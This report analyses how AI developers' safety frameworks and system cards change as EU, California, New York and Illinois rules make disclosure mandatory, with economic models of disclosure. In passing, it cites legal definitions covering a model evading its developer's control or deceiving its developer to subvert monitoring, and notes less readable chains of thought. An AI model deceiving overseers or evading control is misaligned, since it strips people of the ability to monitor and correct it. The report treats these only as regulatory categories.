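# How AI Developers' Safety Disclosures Change When Voluntary Reporting Becomes Mandatory

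## Safety disclosures and the move from pledge to law

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents about the dangers those models may pose and what the companies do to limit them. This reporting was voluntary until August 2025. Since then, the European Union and California have made much of it a legal duty, and laws in New York and Illinois will take effect in January 2027. Mandatory reporting may give readers more information than voluntary reporting did, or it may lead to longer documents that contain less information.

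### Frontier models and the documents about them

A foundation model is a large AI model that is expensive to train, learns from broad data, and can serve many purposes, from chatbots to coding tools. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "frontier model" for the most capable foundation models of the day, so the set of frontier models changes quickly. Its examples from March 2025 included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken.

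Legislators needed a fixed threshold, and they based it on the computing power used in training. California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and they place heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's threshold for its most demanding duties is ten times lower, at 10²⁵. Outsiders have trouble telling which models exceed either threshold because developers seldom publish how much computing power they used. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and pledges by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only three models were above 10²⁶ as of May 2026, none of them Anthropic's. But Anthropic has published a document to meet its statutory obligations, so the true number is probably higher.

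A safety framework is a developer's standing document on how it will assess and manage severe risks from its models. It usually promises that if tests show a model has a specified dangerous capability, known as a "capability threshold", the developer will have certain protections in place before going further. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for models that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Once a model reaches that threshold, the policy requires stronger safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs.

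Frameworks differ a good deal in what else they cover. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that were public in December 2025. All twelve describe protections for models in use, and eleven describe security for the model weights. Nine set capability thresholds. Eight give conditions under which the developer would halt development. Only seven commit the developer to testing that draws out a model's full abilities, and without such testing a developer could easily miss that a model has reached a threshold.

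A system card, also called a model card, is a document that a developer releases with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Unlike the framework, which covers every model the developer builds, a card covers one model at one date. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, list its usual contents as threat models (accounts of how a model could lead to serious harm), evaluation results and the safeguards in place. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, Anthropic reported trials of how much the model helped novices with work relevant to biological weapons, tests of whether it could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and its score on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions.

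The framework and the card are most useful when read together. A reader can compare the test results in the card with the threshold in the framework and judge whether the developer did what it promised.

### How publication began

OpenAI released a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, before any developer had published a framework. In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to publish a report on each significant new model's capabilities, limitations and safety tests. Eight more companies joined that September.

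Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, the same month. The policy defined levels of capability and the protections each level would require, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time. Anthropic also made procedural promises, such as appointing an officer to oversee the policy. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

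Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, days after Google DeepMind's publication. Each promised to publish its own framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. CSIS thinks the text was probably negotiated with the companies in the weeks before the Seoul summit, which would explain why it left them so much room to decide the details. Four more companies signed later, and by December 2025 twelve of the twenty had published frameworks.

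The three earliest of the twelve frameworks were already public when the companies signed at Seoul, so Seoul cannot be credited with all of them. The later ones are hard to attribute. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated frameworks during 2025. The Paris deadline fell in February of that year, the EU duties began in August, and California's law was signed in September. A company that published in 2025 may have been keeping its pledge or preparing for regulation, and the date alone does not show which.

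### When the duties began

Legislators based the laws largely on what developers were already doing. Williams and Freund describe developers' frameworks as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the European Union. CSIS similarly finds that across the American states, the most demanding bills failed and the ones close to industry practice passed. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. He then commissioned the expert report by Bommasani and colleagues, who recommended greater transparency through a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies use their own expertise but must publish enough for others to check them. A year after the veto, he signed a milder bill built around disclosure.

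Europe's duties started first, on 2 August 2025, when the EU's AI Act began imposing binding obligations on developers of general-purpose models. Developers faced no penalties for the first year because the European Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. During that year, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, received information from developers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. The Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models and order corrective measures. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a note by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. As of early December 2026, the European record includes only four months in which developers could be penalized.

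California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is usually known by its bill number, SB 53. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, though according to the National Law Review, some provisions start a year later.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The statute takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the text published in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

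Illinois's law also takes effect on that date, but some of its duties begin later. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies it as the first in the country to require independent safety audits. Under the enrolled text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers must publish a framework and hire an auditor starting on 1 January 2028. The text gives no separate start date for the duty to publish a report with each new model, so that duty appears to begin when the law takes effect in 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) can be read as placing it in 2028.

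The US has no federal counterpart to the safety disclosure laws in the EU and California. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to new models. For now, any evidence of how a legal duty affects safety disclosures has to come from those two jurisdictions.

### Between voluntary and mandatory

Most of the arrangements in force fall between fully voluntary and fully mandatory. The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy was close to fully voluntary, because Anthropic wrote it, could rewrite it, and risked mainly its reputation if it broke it. The Seoul commitments were slightly closer to mandatory because the companies made them to governments, but the text set no penalty for breaking them.

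The EU combines legal obligations with a voluntary code. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity, but it gives little detail on these duties. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) provides that detail. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, in a copy held by Sorbonne University, describe the Code as a voluntary tool that explains how developers can fulfil their obligations. A company that declines to sign must still meet those obligations and show in some other way that it does. According to the Commission, most of the relevant developers have signed.

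SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The statute lists the subjects the framework must cover, including how the developer defines its capability thresholds, but it does not set the thresholds. The developer chooses its own commitments, which then become legally binding. Two companies can therefore have quite different obligations under the same statute, and the one that commits to less has fewer obligations it could violate.

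The laws also leave some reporting voluntary. The Illinois text lets developers use a system card to meet the duty to report on a new model, and it encourages but does not require them to match or exceed industry best practice. Developers can also keep two frameworks. Anthropic publishes a compliance framework, written to satisfy the law, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026, with SB 53 already in force, it removed the older policy's language implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. Readers now need both documents to learn what Anthropic must do and what it intends to do.

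### Two kinds of change

The new duties could change how many developers disclose and how much a reader learns from each disclosure. A law with a revenue threshold and a penalty should lead more developers to disclose, at least among those that had published nothing. But disclosure could easily increase by one measure and not the other. A law might lead a reluctant company to publish its first framework, while lawyers at a more forthcoming company cut every sentence that a prosecutor could use.

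The second sense requires two terms. Informativeness is how much specific, checkable and useful information a disclosure gives readers beyond what they could already assume. Boilerplate is wording so general that it would be true of almost any company.

The safety disclosures that METR quotes vary in how specific they are. Amazon writes in its framework that when a model crosses one of the framework's thresholds, the development team "will apply appropriate safeguards". Any developer could make that commitment, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would show Amazon had broken it. OpenAI, by contrast, reported that before it added safeguards, its deep research model was "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. This finding concerns one model, other testers with access could try to reproduce it, and few readers would have expected a company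 to volunteer it about its own product.

Most wording falls between vague and testable, and a single document can contain both kinds. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, first sets its biological threshold at the point where a model's capabilities "could facilitate biological security threats", which rules out very little. Elsewhere in the same framework, it describes a model that enables someone with only introductory biology to develop a weapon, which an evaluator could design a test for. Even Anthropic's threshold depends on the word "significantly", and people can disagree about how much help is significant.

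METR lists both Amazon and G42 among the nine companies whose frameworks contain capability thresholds. This is correct as a count of which frameworks include thresholds, but that count could rise to all twelve companies without making readers better able to tell when a model has become too dangerous to release.

Who can read a disclosure also matters. Legislators declared their intent "to create more transparency" in the text of SB 53, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), yet some of the reports that the new laws require go to officials in confidence. These reports may be highly informative to a regulator without giving the public any information.

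A clear difference between older and newer documents would not show that the law caused it, because models also became much more capable over the same period, which gave developers more to report and perhaps more to hide. Legislators copied existing practice, so a company that already published detailed frameworks and cards could comply with little change, and the law's effect should be largest among companies that had published least. Vague wording in a compliance framework is not necessarily a result of the law either. Amazon and G42 published the sentences quoted above in early 2025, before any of these duties applied.

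## What the laws require developers to disclose, and to whom

California and the European Union require developers to document much the same things, but for different readers. Developers must publish most of what they produce under California's SB 53. Under the EU's Code, they send a more detailed report to the AI Office and publish at most a summary.

### Who falls under SB 53

SB 53 applies to any company that has trained a frontier model, or has begun training one and intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the text reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, that total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can cross the threshold by continuing to train a model that started below it. "Large frontier developers", which have much fuller duties, are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the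 previous calendar year. A small laboratory therefore counts as large if its parent company has enough revenue, but a start-up with little revenue does not, even if its model is very capable.

The number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations will probably grow quickly. The law firm Crowell & Moring's note *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It also explains that the state laws apply to any developer whose models are available in those states, wherever the developer has its offices. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but can only recommend changes to the Legislature.

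The required disclosures concern "catastrophic risk", which is much narrower than AI safety in the everyday sense. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore excludes a chatbot that harms users one at a time, even if the total number harmed is large.

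### What developers publish in California

A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects. It must describe how the developer sets and tests capability thresholds, what protections it applies when a model reaches one, how it reviews the tests and protections before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and how it uses outside parties to check the results. The framework must also cover the developer's security for unreleased model weights, incident response, internal governance, and use of national and international standards. Finally, it must explain how the developer updates the framework and manages the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

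This list sets the subjects a framework must cover but lets the developer decide how much detail to give. A company that wrote one vague sentence on each subject would have a poor framework but could still argue that it had complied. Legislators called for "standardized, and objective reporting" in the act's findings but prescribed no format, so readers may struggle to compare two frameworks.

Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If a developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public may therefore learn of a change up to a month after it takes effect. The act does not define "material". It also does not require an itemised list of changes, so readers may have to compare the old and new versions themselves.

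SB 53 also requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every frontier developer must give its website address, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. An ordinary product page would include most of this. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and any other steps they took to follow their frameworks. Nearly all the useful information in the report would come from these summaries, but the act sets no minimum level of detail for them. A developer can meet the requirement by including the information in a system card.

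Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for removing it permits, and keep the unredacted version for five years. They do not have to send that version to anyone, so officials do not automatically see redacted material, such as test methods that a company calls a trade secret.

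The act bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. On its face, the ban covers blog posts and voluntary policies as well as the required transparency reports. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

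The act sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a statement the act bans, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. The act requires smaller frontier developers to publish a basic report, but they face no fine for failing to do so because the penalty clause covers only large developers.

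According to a bill analysis on the California Legislature's website, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception, and exempted risk assessments of internally used models from public disclosure.

### What California officials receive in confidence

Large developers must now send Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. They matter because the transparency report is due only at release, and a company may use its most capable model for months before anyone outside hears of it.

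All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The fourth, which does not require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

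The act exempts both kinds of filing from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report on incidents, containing only anonymised and aggregated information. Because the act covers so few developers, the office may find it hard to give much detail without revealing which company was involved.

Officials can also receive information from the public and from employees. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to Cal OES, and the act protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger, to the Attorney General or federal authorities. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. An employee could in principle tell the Attorney General that a company is not following its published framework, which the company's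 own documents are unlikely to show.

### The AI Act and the Code

The AI Act says little about documents of this kind. Article 53 sets transparency and copyright duties for all providers of general-purpose models, including a public summary of training content. For the most advanced models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", Article 55 adds duties on evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and security. None of these four duties, as listed by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, requires publication.

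The documents come from the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues). A developer that signs the chapter commits to writing a framework, with stricter requirements for its contents than California's. The framework must define tiers of risk, justify the criteria for deciding that a risk is acceptable, and outline the protections the developer would need at each tier. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, and state the assumptions behind the estimate. SB 53 does not require an equivalent forecast. Many readers would value this forecast more than a description of internal governance.

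Signatories to the Code must give the AI Office unredacted access to their framework within five business days of approving it internally. The same deadline applies to updates, and every update must include a changelog that describes how and why the framework changed, with a version number and date. California, by contrast, requires developers to explain only material modifications. Signatories must also assess their frameworks at least every 12 months after a model's release and record any failure to follow them.

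For each model, the developer writes a Model Report, which mainly sets out why the developer considers the model's systemic risks acceptable and under what conditions that justification would no longer hold. The developer must also explain its choice of any independent outside evaluator that took part in the testing or, if none did, how it met the Code's conditions for going without one. In the same report, it must tell the AI Office about developments that could change the risks more widely. One of the Code's examples is a model whose chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, has become harder for people to read.

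A developer must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. It can take up to 15 more business days if the Office believes it is acting in good faith and it first supplies an interim report, which must already contain the justification. For its most capable models, the developer must send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will go on the market in less than a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer". The last exemption roughly covers models no riskier than a reference model whose risks the developer can already treat as acceptable.

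The public receives much less information. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summarised versions of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove material from the summaries to keep safeguards effective and to protect sensitive commercial information. A published Model Report summary must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the protections in place. A developer does not have to publish a Model Report summary for a model that is similarly safe or safer, or a framework summary if all its models are similarly safe or safer.

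Measure 10.2 does not specify who decides when publication is necessary. Presumably the developer decides first and the AI Office can challenge that decision. A company could argue that once the Office has the full report, publishing a summary does not reduce risk any further. Critics could answer that outside researchers find mistakes a regulator misses, so publication is part of assessing the risk. Both readings are possible, and they lead to very different amounts of public information.

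### Who signed the Code, and what the others owe

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI and Cohere. The Code has three chapters, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to providers of the most advanced models, so the number of signatories greatly overstates the number of Model Reports to expect.

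xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). It therefore makes the same commitments on frameworks and Model Reports as the chapter's other signatories, but must show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). The second complaint has some merit, since the forecasts and changelogs appear in the Code but not in the Act's four safety duties. The Code's defenders can reply that a regulator needs some record of a company's risk assessment to check that it was done.

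The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that developers who refuse the Code must still meet the Act's duties. Meta, which refused it, doesn't have to write a Model Report or follow the Code's timetable, but it must still be able to show the AI Office that it evaluated any model with systemic risk and dealt with what it found. Outsiders have no template to check this against, and Meta has not promised them a summary.

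Signing the Code does not guarantee that a company complies with the Act. CSET describes a presumption of conformity, under which regulators assume that a developer who follows the Code meets the Act. But the Code's statement of objectives includes the caveat that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Signatories get a simpler way to demonstrate compliance, but the AI Office can still disagree.

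Providers have longer to comply, until August 2027, for models that were already on the market when the duties began, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began.

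The EU's potential penalties are much larger than California's. For a company with $10 billion in worldwide annual revenue, the EU maximum of 3 percent of that revenue would be $300 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation.

### What New York and Illinois add

Both states largely copied California's law. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from the audits in Illinois. CSIS sees an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and points to similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

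New York's RAISE Act, in the final text published by the New York State Senate, requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten subjects. California's law uses "approaches" instead of "handles" and omits "in detail". This small difference gives New York's Attorney General a firmer basis for objecting to a boilerplate framework. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

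New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the system. Large developers must file a statement with the office that identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, or face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed. Outsiders can seldom tell which companies have crossed the computing threshold, so it will help them to see which ones accept that they are covered. The office can also write new rules, and the act allows it to consider requiring more information after incidents. California gave Cal OES no comparable power to expand what developers disclose.

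According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), New York first passed a version of the RAISE Act that required audits, then dropped the requirement after months of negotiation in which industry had heavy influence. State senator Andrew Gounardes has since introduced a bill that would have outside verifiers check whether developers comply with their frameworks (New York State Senate).

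Illinois kept the audit requirement, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls a significant step beyond the other two states. Each large developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have worked with technical experts in frontier-model safety, and there may not be many such firms. These requirements are taken from the engrossed bill published by the Illinois General Assembly, and the law firm Latham & Watkins describes the same audit duty, start date and penalties in the signed act.

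The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the act. The developer may restrict this access, for example by requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises or by limiting note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer substantially complied, explains any material deviations, assesses internal controls and describes the audit's methods. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also receive the redacted copy. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports that officials hold from public records requests, which suggests the drafters expected officials to obtain some.

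An audit of this kind can reveal that a company promised a test and never ran it, which readers of the published documents could almost never discover. But the auditor checks compliance with the law, and through it with the developer's own framework, so a company that made weak promises, such as by setting its thresholds very high, could pass every year.

Illinois makes smaller changes too. Large developers must provide the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, which should make companies easier to compare. Incident reports are due within 72 hours, the maximum fines match New York's, and there will again be a published list of the large developers that have filed statements.

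### Where each item goes

The table below shows who receives each main item of information. The EU entries apply to developers that have signed the Code's safety chapter. The New York and Illinois entries describe duties that have not yet begun.

| Item of information | Public | Regulator only | Not required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full safety framework | California, New York, Illinois (redactions allowed) | EU (unredacted) | |
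| Reasons for a material change to the framework | California, New York, Illinois | EU | |
| Changelog for every framework update | | EU | California, New York, Illinois |
| Summary of a new model's risk assessments and results | California, New York, Illinois; EU if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks | | EU in other cases |
| Justification for treating a model's risks as acceptable | | EU | California, New York, Illinois |
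| Forecast of when a model will exceed the highest risk tier reached so far | | EU | California, New York, Illinois |
| Involvement of outside evaluators | California, New York, Illinois | EU | |
| Detailed description of the model's architecture | | EU (on request) | California, New York, Illinois |
| Regular summaries of risk from internal use | | California, New York, Illinois | EU |
| Individual incident reports | | California, New York, Illinois, EU | |
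| Independent audit of compliance | Illinois, from 2028 (redacted) | | California, New York, EU |

California requires developers to publish more items than the EU does, but much of what they publish can be brief. Only the EU requires the items that would be hardest to fill with boilerplate, such as the forecast and the justification for accepting a risk, and developers send these to the AI Office.

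### One release under both sets of rules

Imagine a developer with $2 billion in revenue that has signed the Code and is about to release its first frontier model. It notifies the European Commission on 3 August 2026 that the model falls under the AI Act's rules for systemic risk, and releases it in California and the EU on Monday 5 October. On 16 November it approves a material change to the single framework it uses for both jurisdictions.

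| Deadline | Document | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| When training begins | California: safety framework | Public |
| 31 August, then five business days to send it | EU: approved framework, unredacted | AI Office |
| 5 October | California: transparency report, or a system card with the same contents | Public |
| 5 October, or 26 October with an interim report first | EU: Model Report | AI Office |
| No fixed date | EU: summaries of the framework and Model Report, if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks | Public |
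| Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | California: summary of any assessment of risk from internal use | Cal OES |
| 23 November | EU: revised framework with changelog | AI Office |
| 16 December | California: revised framework with justification | Public |
| 5 April 2027, unless an exception applies | EU: updated Model Report | AI Office |

The first deadline comes early because SB 53 covers a company as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10²⁶ operations, if its revenue was high enough the year before. The 31 August date follows from the Code, which requires the developer to approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. On 5 October the public can read the California report, while the AI Office should also have the developer's full argument that the model is safe enough to sell. If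 the developer uses the 15-day extension, even the Office will have only the interim version of that argument for the model's first three weeks on the market.

Suppose thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt. Under the Code, the developer must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning of the theft, updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Under SB 53, it doesn't have to report the theft, because stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If someone later uses the stolen model to injure people, the developer must report the incident to California within 15 days of discovering that.

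## Why a legal duty can raise or lower informativeness

Under both sets of rules, developers still have a lot of choice about how much they reveal. Economists have studied this kind of choice since about 1980, mostly in sellers and listed companies. Their best-known result suggests that disclosure laws should be unnecessary.

### The unraveling argument

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) explains the argument with boxes of apples. Buyers can see from its size that a box holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can be vague or silent about it, but cannot lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by promising at least seven. If the seller says nothing, they should conclude that the box is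 empty. The seller gains nothing by holding back and so states the true number.

The same logic applies to a group of sellers. The best of the silent sellers has a reason to speak, because otherwise buyers will treat it like the others. Once it has spoken, the next best has the same reason to speak. Silence "unravels" until only the worst seller says nothing, and buyers can infer that it is the worst. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who can conceal data but not misreport it.

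AI developers do not behave this way. If they did, every company with respectable test results would have published them long ago, and SB 53 would have changed almost nothing. Eight of the Seoul signatories had still published no framework by December 2025.

The argument depends on readers being able to check claims easily. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which a patient cannot verify because it is unclear what "best" means. Amazon's promise to apply "appropriate safeguards" has the same problem. Milgrom also assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is concealing something. Readers of a system card usually can't tell, because they don't know which tests the developer ran.

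### Disclosure costs and the five developers

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed that unraveling can stop early if disclosure is costly. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) says these costs include verifying the information and dealing with reactions from regulators, customers or competitors.

Suppose five developers have safety scores of 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. Each can publish proof of its score but loses 15 points by doing so. Readers know the five scores but not which silent developer has which, so they rate every silent developer at the silent group's average.

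1. At first all five are silent, and readers judge each of them at 60. By publishing, the developer at 100 would keep 85 points after the cost and the developer at 80 would keep 65. Both publish.
2. The silent developers are now at 60, 40 and 20, with an average of 40. The developer at 60 would keep 45 by publishing, so it publishes too.
3. The last two average 30. The developer at 40 would keep only 25 by publishing, and the developer at 20 would keep only 5. Both stay silent.

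Now suppose a law forces all five to publish their exact quality.

| Safety quality | Without a mandate | Result | With a mandate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Publishes | 85 | Publishes | 85 |
| 80 | Publishes | 65 | Publishes | 65 |
| 60 | Publishes | 45 | Publishes | 45 |
| 40 | Silent | 30 | Publishes | 25 |
| 20 | Silent | 30 | Publishes | 5 |

The mandate changes the behaviour of only the bottom two developers. Readers can now tell them apart. The developer at 40 ends up worse off because its rating rises by only 10 points, while publishing costs 15. A company might therefore oppose a disclosure law even if the law would improve its reputation.

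The result depends on the numbers. If publishing cost less than 10 points, the developer at 40 would publish voluntarily, so a standard template that lowered the cost could partly replace a mandate. That developer would also publish if the worst developer were at 0 instead of 20, because the last two would then average only 20. Bertomeu and colleagues make the general point that costs do not always prevent full disclosure, especially when very bad outcomes are common. When readers suspect that some silent developers are reckless, mediocre developers have more reason to publish.

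The outcome also depends on what readers expect. If they had assumed from the start that only the worst developer stays silent, they would have rated a silent developer at 20, and the developer at 40 would have published. That outcome is also stable. Bertomeu and colleagues propose selecting the stable outcome in which silent firms get the highest rating, which here is the one with two silent developers.

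AI developers may withhold safety warnings partly because of how rivals would respond. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. A public warning helps defenders prepare. But advanced projects produce such findings more often, so the warning is also evidence that the laboratory is ahead, and a competitor may respond by speeding up its own research. Laboratories with a valuable lead lose the most from this, so silence is more common among the most advanced. This differs from the five-developer example, in which the least safe companies stay silent.

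Ding's main example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". OpenAI later expanded its own programme for giving trusted users access to cybersecurity tools, but public records do not show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

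### Doubt and trusting readers

Managers can stay silent even when publishing is free. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information that is not commercially sensitive. One explanation is that outsiders cannot tell whether a silent manager has any information.

Suppose there are ten developers, two at each of the five quality levels, and one of each pair has never tested its models. Publishing costs nothing, but the untested developers have no results to publish. The tested developers at 100, 80 and 60 publish. The tested ones at 40 and 20 stay silent, as do the five untested ones, and the silent group averages about 51. A developer that knows it is at 40 therefore looks better if it stays silent. A duty to publish results would reveal the quality of the two silent developers that had tested their models, but little about the five that had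 not.

Readers may also be too trusting. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested the unraveling argument in a laboratory with 324 participants, most of them undergraduates. In each of 45 rounds, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could report it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. In theory, senders should report every number except perhaps 1.

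Senders reported a 4 or 5 more than 90 percent of the time, but a 2 only 44.5 percent of the time and a 1 only 11 percent. Hiding a 2 was more profitable than reporting it because receivers guessed too high when senders reported nothing. Without feedback, receivers' average guess after silence was about 2.2 or 2.3. It fell to 1.9 in sessions where participants saw the true number after every round, and behaviour in those sessions eventually matched the theory. Showing participants the overall disclosure rates late in a session did not have the same effect.

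Readers of safety documents get little feedback of this kind, because they rarely learn what a silent developer knew. In the five-developer example, if readers kept rating silent developers at 60 regardless of who had already published, the developer at 60 would also stay silent, and a mandate would change the disclosures of three developers instead of two. Regulators and specialist researchers are presumably more suspicious of silence than undergraduates in a laboratory, but the general public may not be.

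### How a duty can make developers say less

The example so far assumes that the mandate forces each developer to publish its exact quality, which SB 53 does not do. Suppose instead that developers can satisfy the law with boilerplate at almost no cost, while the risk of prosecution over a precise statement raises the cost of real disclosure from 15 points to 35.

If developers start from their positions before the law, the one at 60 would now keep 25 points by being precise. That is less than the 30 at which readers judge uninformative developers, so it switches to boilerplate. The three vague developers then average 40, and the developer at 80 stays precise because it keeps 45. The law has increased the number of documents from three to five but reduced the number of informative ones from three to two.

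This happens only if the legal risk is large. If it had added 10 points instead of 20, the developer at 60 would have kept 35 and not changed its behavior. SB 53's maximum fine is small for the companies it covers, though a public prosecution could harm them more than the fine.

Liability should affect promises more than test results. Since SB 53 makes frameworks binding, a developer can be held liable for breaking any specific promise in them. A truthful account of a past test carries less risk because it doesn't commit the developer to anything.

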